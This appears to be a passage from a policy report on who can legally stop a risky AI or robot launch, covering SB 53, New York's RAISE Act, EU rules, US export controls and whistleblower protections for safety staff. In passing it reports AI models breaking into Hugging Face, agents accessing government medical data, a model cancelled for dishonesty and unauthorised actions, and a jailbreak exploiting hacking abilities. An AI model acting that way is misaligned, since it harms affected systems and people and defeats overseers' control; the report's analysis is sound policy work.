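| EU Machinery Regulation | January 2027 | Someone to sign a declaration of conformity | Yes, but the company can pick another signatory |
| EU Product Liability Directive | December 2026 | Nobody | No |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | 1972 | Nobody | No |

### California makes companies keep their own promises

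SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk that covers "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" and their "internal governance practices". A company could meet both requirements by writing that the chief executive reads the safety team's report and then decides.

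But the company must also "comply with" whatever it publishes. If its framework required the safety lead's signature and the chief executive launched without it, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 can therefore make an internal rule legally binding. A boss can still rewrite her own policy, as Baker and colleagues object, but the company has to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

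This gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so a rejection wouldn't by itself break SB 53. A company that gave its safety lead a veto would take on a legal risk that OpenAI has avoided.

A less obvious provision, which may help safety leads more, forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a safety lead writes in a memo that a model's safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate, and two days later the company announces that they are sufficient. The chief executive may honestly disagree with the safety lead, but the company would have to explain why its announcement was reasonable despite the memo.

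The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size. Even for one with $500 million in annual revenue, it is 0.2% of a year's sales. Only the attorney general can sue. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, like the one in OpenAI's newer framework, requires a single large incident, so it would not cover a chatbot that harmed thousands of teenagers one at a time.

### What California has enforced so far

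OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Three weeks later a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its latest releases. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and hadn't done so. If the group is right, the state could prove a violation by showing that the assessments weren't published, without having to prove that the model was too dangerous to release. That makes such a case easier to win but less useful for deciding whether a launch should have gone ahead.

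California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and announced an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the deception claim as being about safety.

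The state can pursue public nuisance and deception claims without SB 53, which is much newer than either kind of claim. The allegations also concern how OpenAI developed and tested its models, which a power limited to public launches wouldn't have covered.

OpenAI's strongest legal backing for a power to halt a release still comes from its agreements with two attorneys general. These agreements cover its board committee and do not apply to other companies.

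### New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier draft, published by the New York State Senate, came much closer than the final law to creating a safety lead with legal standing. It would have required a company to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", and an outside auditor would have checked each year whether those people had enough power. The draft would also have banned releasing a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

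A safety lead could have cited that ban to argue against a launch. Telling the chief executive that a launch might be illegal is a stronger argument than telling her it is unwise, even if they disagree about what counts as unreasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection has some merit, because a company can't know in advance what a court will consider an unreasonable risk. In March 2026 Hochul signed the amendments, which aligned the act with California's law.

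The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not include the ban or the requirement to designate senior staff. It imposes the same duty to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days.

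New York forbids companies to release or even develop a large model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts for official questions. So the state can stop a launch over a missing statement, but the statement doesn't have to show that anyone considered the model safe. The Department of Financial Services, which will enforce the act, has broad power to write further rules and could ask for more.

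### Europe tells companies when to stop

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused.

The Code comes closer than either state law to a rule against unsafe launches. Signatories promise to "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if its systemic risks are "determined to be acceptable". If the risks are too high, they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. Signatories choose their own criteria for acceptable risk and judge for themselves whether a model meets them.

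Under the Code, companies should also divide four responsibilities among suitable people: overseeing risk management, managing risk, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. A company can meet the oversight requirement by assigning it to a board committee. For monitoring, the Code's example is a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development. Anthropic's arrangement in 2025 wouldn't match that example, because its Responsible Scaling Officer was also its chief science officer.

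A company could follow all this and still give its chief risk officer no power to refuse a launch. The chief executive could decide that the risk was acceptable. The officer would still have a separate reporting line, resources and a duty to monitor, and the bank studies suggest these may matter more than a formal veto.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, 3% is $900 million, or 900 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. As of December 2026, it has had these powers for only four months, so it's too early to judge how readily it will use them.

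### European rules for robots

The General Product Safety Regulation bans the sale of dangerous consumer products in the EU. It applies where more specific laws don't, and requires companies to have internal processes for product safety. Each product also needs a responsible business based in the EU, which can be the manufacturer, an importer or a hired representative. This business keeps the technical documents available and deals with the authorities. If the household-robot company were Californian, it could hire a firm in Rotterdam that had never seen the robot working.

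The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires someone to sign a declaration that a machine meets the EU's safety requirements. Without the declaration, the company can't legally sell the machine. The manufacturer chooses who signs. If the safety lead refused because a robot arm had failed to stop in three trials, the company could authorise the head of product to sign instead.

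For some robots, the regulation adds a check that the chief executive can't easily replace. If a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", an independent organisation must examine either the design or the manufacturer's quality system. A robot arm that learned when to stop for people might need this check, but an arm that uses a simple pressure switch might not. The regulation excludes certain electrical household appliances that other EU laws cover, so the maker of a home robot would first have to work out which rules apply.

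The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. That could make it more relevant than SB 53 to the lonely teenagers.

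Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and, if it refuses, can presume that the product was defective. A judge could therefore read the safety lead's memo about the arm. This should make a chief executive more careful about overriding a written objection, but it may also tempt managers to ask for objections by phone to avoid a written record.

### The Gree case and personal liability

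American law doesn't require approval before a company sells a household robot. But under the Consumer Product Safety Act, manufacturers, distributors and retailers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission "immediately" if they learn that a product may have a seriously dangerous defect. The commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, and normally gives companies no more than ten working days to investigate first.

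The duty to report covers products already on the market, so the household-robot company wouldn't have to report the arm while every robot was still in the laboratory. Once it started selling them, what it had learned in testing would count toward whether it had to report. The safety lead could tell the chief executive that if the robot shipped on Friday with a known dangerous defect, the company might have to report it to the government the following week, before the fix planned for next month was ready.

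Executives have gone to prison for breaching this duty. Gree, a Chinese manufacturer, made dehumidifiers that could overheat and catch fire. Two executives of its American distributor, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, received reports of the danger in 2012 but didn't tell the commission until 2013. In November 2023 a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted them of failing to report but acquitted them of fraud and conspiracy. They were the first individuals to be criminally convicted under this part of the Act. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40.

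Gree's companies had already agreed in 2021 to pay $91 million to resolve their own criminal case. Because the company pays a fine like that, an executive may treat it as a cost to weigh against the profits from a launch. A prison sentence falls on the executive personally, and insurance can't cover it.

This strengthens a safety lead's bargaining position. The chief executive now has a personal reason to listen. The safety lead's warning also makes it harder for the chief executive to claim ignorance later, which matters because the crime requires a knowing and wilful failure to report. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the safety lead gains some real authority without any change to the company's rules.

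However, Chu and Loh went to prison for failing to report a danger, and a company could launch a product recklessly and still meet that duty by reporting the defect promptly. The Act covers consumer products such as a home robot, but probably not a chatbot that people use through a website. SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalise the company, so an AI executive who overrode a safety lead would face no personal penalty under either law.

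The safety lead can also be personally liable. An employee who signs a certificate knowing it is false may share the blame, and one with an impressive title but no power to stop a launch is easy to scapegoat. Safety leads therefore have good reason to put objections in writing and to refuse a role that carries responsibility without authority. Fear of prosecution might also make them too cautious. They could delay a software update that would prevent ten injuries because it might cause one traceable to their signature.

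### How Washington took two models offline

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government assess their most advanced models before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the government would have up to 30 days to do so. The order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

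Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls normally limit the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers because it saw no other way to comply. According to Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a commentary opposed to licensing, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had written that Anthropic would need a special licence to distribute the models.

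Officials feared that attackers could use a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards, to exploit the models' hacking abilities. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had told the government about the jailbreak. Officials first asked Anthropic to hold the models back, and a White House official told Politico that the government had resorted to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us".

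Until then, the government could only give advice, which Anthropic could reject. The directive gave the government a veto, which still worked three days after the launch because Anthropic hosted the models itself and hadn't published their weights.

Anthropic argued that one narrow jailbreak didn't justify recalling a product from hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. They thought the models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", so the restrictions took useful tools from defenders without taking much from attackers.

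Both objections are serious, but neither settles whether the models were safe enough. Every model may have some jailbreaks, and how much a jailbreak matters depends on what an attacker can do with it. The government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders couldn't check whether this jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic claimed.

The restrictions on Mythos 5 eased after two weeks. Stratfor reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Anthropic to release the model to a small set of approved organisations. This resembled the restricted launch Anthropic had chosen for Mythos Preview in April, except that the government now had to approve the customers.

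### The request to delay GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on the day that Mythos 5 partly returned. At the government's request, the company first released it to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Altman announced this as "bad news". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical analysis from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites an Axios report that the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July. The general release was therefore delayed by at least 12 days.

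OpenAI could legally have refused. But the government had just taken a competitor's models offline after a similar request, so OpenAI's agreement may not have been very voluntary. The company said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default".

Both cases suggest that outside pressure could either help or hinder a safety lead. A lead who wanted another week to fix a jailbreak could now point out that the government might pull the product after launch, which would set the company back by far more than a week. But once officials have approved a model, the lead may find it harder to object on other grounds, because the head of product can ask why the company should be stricter than the government.

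### The framework that nobody outside has seen

The government has since set up a formal process. The June order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, then design a framework under which a company can ask whether its unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify for review (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, 2026). CBS News reported in August that the framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026).

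The White House didn't publish its framework for testing AI models. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found that many of the details were confidential, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported no change in September. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still asked which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Conner also wrote the think tank's analysis, so the two pieces represent one critic's view, but the basic complaint seems reasonable, because outsiders can't tell whether a company must wait for an answer, what result would count as a failure, or who in government makes the decision.

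The secrecy is partly justified, because publishing the details of a hacking test could help companies train models to pass it or show attackers what to look for. But the government could still publish who decides, how long they have and how a company can appeal.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded in June that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary system of approval before release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* viewed the order itself more favourably. It argued that a proper mandatory system would need a government test for when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold anyway.

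### Should the company decide at all?

*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, criticised the June directive but argued that private companies shouldn't determine "what risks society should bear". Jackson returned to the argument in the same publication after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. He added that OpenAI had lost some trust because it had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

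The economic reason for this view is that a company collects the profits from a launch but may pay for only part of the harm. Suppose a model would earn £100 million and has a 1% chance of causing £20 billion of damage, of which the company could pay at most £1 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm to the public is £200 million, twice the profit, but the company's expected loss is only £10 million. A chief executive who considered only the company's finances would launch, while a safety lead who counted the full harm would object, even if they agreed on every test result.

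Opponents of licensing reply that governments have incentives of their own. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, first on safety and later perhaps on what a model may say. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, fears that officials could favour a company in which the president's family had invested. Both describe a risk that a company's own safety lead doesn't pose, because a safety lead has no power over competitors.

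A second objection is that approval would be slow. Thirty days is a long time when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only seven weeks after cancelling its predecessor. Stratfor warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Out of Control expects companies to hold back useful tools if officials can withdraw them without explanation. A month's delay does the public little harm if the new model is slightly better at writing emails, but more if it would help hospitals repair flaws that criminals are already exploiting.

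Government approval could also give false reassurance, because the public could easily take it to mean that a model was safe in every respect. The classified test measures hacking ability and might not detect the dishonesty and unauthorised actions that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. An AI regulator would probably also depend on companies' own test results, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's staff.

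The two sides agree more than they first appear to, because the June directive satisfied almost nobody. Transformer called it "arbitrary, post-hoc". Out of Control opposes an approval system modelled on the one for medicines, but urges Congress to pass a law with clear standards and open procedures. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to reverse the decision. Days before the directive affected its own models, Anthropic had called for governments to be able to block dangerous releases.

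People still disagree about whether a launch should require the government's approval or only be subject to its veto. If every advanced model needs approval, an understaffed agency will delay harmless launches along with dangerous ones. Under a veto, launches go ahead unless officials learn of a problem and act in time. In June they learned of the jailbreak from Amazon after the models were in use.

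## What protects a safety lead who says no?

A California company can usually dismiss its safety lead without giving a reason. A contract or a board can make this harder. State law also forbids retaliation against employees who report lawbreaking and, at developers of the largest AI models, against those who report certain catastrophic risks. But a safety lead who objects to a dangerous but legal launch may have no protection. OpenAI dismissed a product-policy executive in January 2026 and three safety researchers that autumn. It denies that their safety concerns were the reason, and all four dispute its account.

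### How a dismissal defeats a veto

Suppose the household-robot company can't launch without its safety lead's signature, and on Wednesday the lead refuses to sign because the arm failed to stop in three trials. The chief executive can dismiss the lead on Thursday. If the company follows VDA's rule for vacant posts, the lead's responsibilities then return to whoever delegated them, which may well be the chief executive. If so, she could sign the form herself on Friday without breaking any rule.

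Few chief executives would openly fire a safety lead for refusing to approve a launch, since the engineers would notice and a court might later ask about the timing. But the lead knows it could happen, and may sign to keep the job. Baker and colleagues argued that a boss can always take back authority she has handed out, and dismissing the person who holds it is one way to do so.

A company can also punish objectors without firing them. Boeing's managers could influence their certifiers' pay, and Figure's former head of product safety alleges that his meetings with the chief executive became less frequent before the company dismissed him. An employee would struggle to prove that a change in pay or access was retaliation.

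### Contracts and boards

Under California's default rule, either side can end a job at any time if it has no fixed term. A contract can instead list the grounds for dismissal and state that refusing in good faith to approve a release is not one of them. It can also reduce the lead's financial loss if they are dismissed. Suppose the robot safety lead would forfeit £600,000 of shares on leaving and thinks that refusing to sign carries a one-in-five chance of dismissal. Refusing then has an expected cost of £120,000, before any lost salary. If the contract lets the lead keep the shares after a dismissal without good cause, the lead no longer faces that cost.

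Such a contract protects the lead better than it protects the public. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost the robot company £1 million, so a chief executive who thought only about money would still rather dismiss the lead and let them leave with £600,000 of shares than wait.

A safety lead who reports to the board can appeal to it, but appealing can be risky. In 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later gave a different account, summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. He said he had written a memo about protecting the company's models from espionage, and that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it with the board after a security incident. This is only his side of the story,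 but if he is right, OpenAI treated going to the board as misconduct. A safety lead would want a written promise that the company won't treat an appeal to the board that way.

Requiring the board's consent to a dismissal is a stronger protection. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive forbids a bank to remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. OpenAI's leadership, by contrast, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decline to renew them. If the robot company had the banks' rule, the chief executive would have to explain to the directors on Thursday why she wanted to dismiss the safety lead the day before a launch. The directors might still agree, particularly if the chief executive had chosen most of them.

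### Internal channels

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously. Under the text published by FindLaw, the company must give the employee monthly updates and show the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director a report accuses.

OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" in June 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Such a hotline suits a junior engineer better than a safety lead, because the lead's colleagues would recognise an objection they had already heard in the launch meeting. It can also be too slow. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after cancelling its predecessor, so a complaint passed to the directors in a quarterly report could arrive after the launch it concerned.

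A reporting channel also depends on someone acting on the concerns raised. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. This account comes from a letter by 20 Democratic House members citing The New York Times, as reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). A ban on retaliation wouldn't have solved this problem, because the executives heard the warning and carried on.

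### What California law covers

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report something they have reasonable cause to believe violates the law. They can report it to a government agency, their boss, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, so a safety lead who wouldn't sign a false test certificate would have a good case. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the section doesn't cover reports of a serious danger that breaks no law.

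SB 53 partly fills this gap for AI companies. It protects "covered" employees, defined in FindLaw's text as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. Their reports can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate.

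The head of safety at a company like OpenAI might write to the chief executive that a new model's safeguards against biological weapons are inadequate. The memo can count as a protected report, even if no one contacts the attorney general, because the chief executive has authority over the head of safety. The head of safety needs reasonable cause to believe the danger is real, but doesn't have to be right.

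The danger must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading human control. The danger could qualify if a model might attack hospitals on its own, but probably wouldn't if the model would help a criminal gang attack them.

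LawAI worries that the threshold will deter people, because nobody can calculate how many deaths a new kind of risk might cause. It's also unclear how many of a company's staff are covered, though a head of safety almost certainly is. Contractors aren't covered, even though AI companies often hire them to test models. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill.

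If a company retaliates, the rules of proof favour the employee. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can issue a temporary order against the company, and must consider whether the dismissal will make others afraid to report. But the company can discipline the employee for unrelated conduct, so a well-documented breach of its information rules would be a strong defence.

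The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee for damages and legal fees is a bigger threat to the company, but a win two years later would come too late to stop the launch.

### When the launch is dangerous but legal

Many objections a safety lead might raise fall outside both Californian laws. For example, releasing the chatbot that isolates lonely teenagers may break no law and wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk. The company could dismiss a safety lead who objected, and the lead might have no whistleblower claim.

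In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive in charge of product policy who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to the launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with the issues she had raised.

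The timing warrants scrutiny, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed her, and outsiders haven't seen the evidence for the discrimination allegation. Even if she could prove that her objection contributed to her dismissal, she would still have to show that a whistleblower law protected it. Offering an adult mode to adults is generally legal, so her claim might depend on whether she had warned that the product would break a law protecting children.

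Safety leads at robot and car companies may be better protected. A federal consumer product law protects manufacturers' employees who report, or refuse to take part in, what they reasonably believe is a violation of product safety rules. If the household robot shipped with a known dangerous defect and the company failed to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the safety lead could report that. A similar law protects car industry employees who report vehicle defects.

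| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Does it cover a legal but risky launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | No |
| SB 53 | Certain safety staff at developers of the largest models | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Only if the risk is catastrophic |
| US consumer product law | Employees of manufacturers and sellers | Violations of product safety law | No |
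| US vehicle safety law | Employees of carmakers, suppliers and dealers | Defects and violations | Yes, if the danger is a defect |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI company staff | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers | Yes |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and their relatives | Breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat its purpose | Sometimes |

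A large AI developer could narrow the gap itself by promising in its published framework not to launch without the safety lead's signature. SB 53 makes such promises binding and any employee can report a breach, so a safety lead who objected to a launch without the signature would be reporting a violation of state law.

### What Congress has proposed

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of the gap. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law by August. Any version still pending when the new Congress begins in January 2027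 will lapse.

Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in as an example. If an employee had foreseen it and warned a government body, current law might not have protected them. The proposed standard would have helped, and federal law has long applied it to government employees.

But a danger must still be specific. The testers who felt that OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off probably couldn't have met the standard before the launch, because they hadn't worked out what harm the update would do.

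A different bill could weaken the existing protections. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a law that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on the wording, it might remove SB 53's whistleblower protection without replacing it. Section 1102.5 would be more likely to survive because it isn't an AI law.

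### How Europe compares

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more people than California law does. It covers contractors as well as employees, and LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which would matter in San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. In some cases it also protects people who go public, such as when the public is in imminent danger. If a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons.

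The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Like section 1102.5, it mainly covers breaches of law, but its definition of a breach includes acts that defeat the purpose of a rule. A safety lead could argue that a company committed such a breach by splitting a dangerous release into small steps to avoid a safety assessment. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, AI companies should also not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

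Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company can't dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. An AI safety lead has no equivalent protection, so a company could find it easier to punish a safety lead than a data protection officer for raising an objection. Most European countries do, however, require a valid reason for any dismissal.

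### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. None of them is known to have had the power to block a release. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni worked on the same investigation, and Wang managed safety programmes.

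OpenAI said it had found that the safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company also described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), but didn't disclose the specific violations. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

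In later coverage, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. Constantin reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research.

The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Communicating with METR was part of his job. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. The researchers say she had been given access for recruiting and asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it. They say that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working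 with other companies to make sure AI models can still be monitored. The researchers say he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

OpenAI has good reason to control who learns how it builds its models, and disappearing messages make it hard to check what somebody shared. But many people use these messages for privacy, and using them doesn't show that anyone leaked anything. OpenAI calls its rules clear, while the researchers recall the company developing its policies during the investigation. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the rules that applied at the time, and doing so shouldn't reveal anything about its models.

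Whistleblower law might not help the three researchers much. The House Democrats called them "apparent whistleblowers", but SB 53 doesn't list an outside research group among its recipients. The researchers defend themselves by saying they were doing their jobs, which is different from saying they reported a danger.

They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible, especially since OpenAI hasn't explained what is and isn't allowed, but it's hard for outsiders to check because frightened employees tend to keep quiet. An anonymous survey like Boeing's would be better evidence. They had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November the company named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

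The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November.

### Resignation as a last resort

A safety lead who has lost the argument can still resign, and the chief executive can't overrule that, but resigning can be expensive. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. An employee with a mortgage and no savings might have signed. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

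That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, reprinted by VentureBeat, asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent organisations. SB 53 now requires part of what they asked for, and forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. A confidentiality agreement may still limit what a departing safety lead can tell a journalist.

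Public departures may have helped to create a body that can now halt a launch at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the company's research on controlling very advanced AI, left in May 2024. Later that month OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee, which VentureBeat described as the company's attempt to meet concerns about its safety practices on its own terms. That September OpenAI announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release over safety concerns, and the agreements with the attorneys general strengthened this power in 2025.

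Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got a faster response. He had gone public with his fear that AI would escape human control, and his letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were soon negotiating a safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that sources told the news site Semafor his resignation was a large part of the motive. Coxon had worked on training models, so evidently someone doesn't need a safety post to be heard. The Hugging Face break-in that summer had probably made Congress more willing to listen.

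None of these resignations is known to have stopped a launch, and they removed people who might have objected to the next one. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that departures had badly depleted OpenAI's staff working on the dangers of highly advanced AI. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced in July 2026 that he was leaving, days before the company's models attacked Hugging Face.

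A threat to resign may be more effective than a resignation, particularly if others would leave too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within five days. They were defending a chief executive, but a safety lead whose testers and engineers would also quit could make a launch very difficult.

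## How should the power to stop a launch be designed?

Requiring a safety lead's signature stops some unsafe launches and delays some safe ones. The requirement is usually worthwhile if an unsafe release does several times as much harm as a needless delay, but only if the safety lead judges the product independently of the people who built it. A company also has to decide who can overrule the lead, what happens if nobody signs, and what the lead's pay depends on. There is little direct evidence on these choices from AI or robot companies, so the arguments come mostly from economic models and other industries.

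### What does a second signature cost?

Anyone who approves launches can err by releasing something unsafe or by holding back something safe. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares organisations in which two people must both approve a project with organisations in which either can approve it alone. Requiring both approvals lets fewer bad projects through but also blocks more good ones.

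Suppose a company has 100 candidate releases, 10 of which are unsafe. Its product staff pass 95% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. An independent safety lead passes 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. If a launch needs both signatures, the company releases 90 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 76.95 safe products and 10 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.6 unsafe ones.

| Rule | Safe releases (of 90) | Unsafe releases (of 10) |
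|---|---|---|
| Product staff decide alone | 85.5 | 3 |
| Both must sign | 76.95 | 0.6 |
| Both must sign, but the chief executive overrides half the safety refusals | 81.2 | 1.8 |
| Both must sign, but an equally accurate second reviewer hears appeals | 84.6 | 1.1 |
| Both must sign, but the safety lead copies the product staff | 85.5 | 3 |

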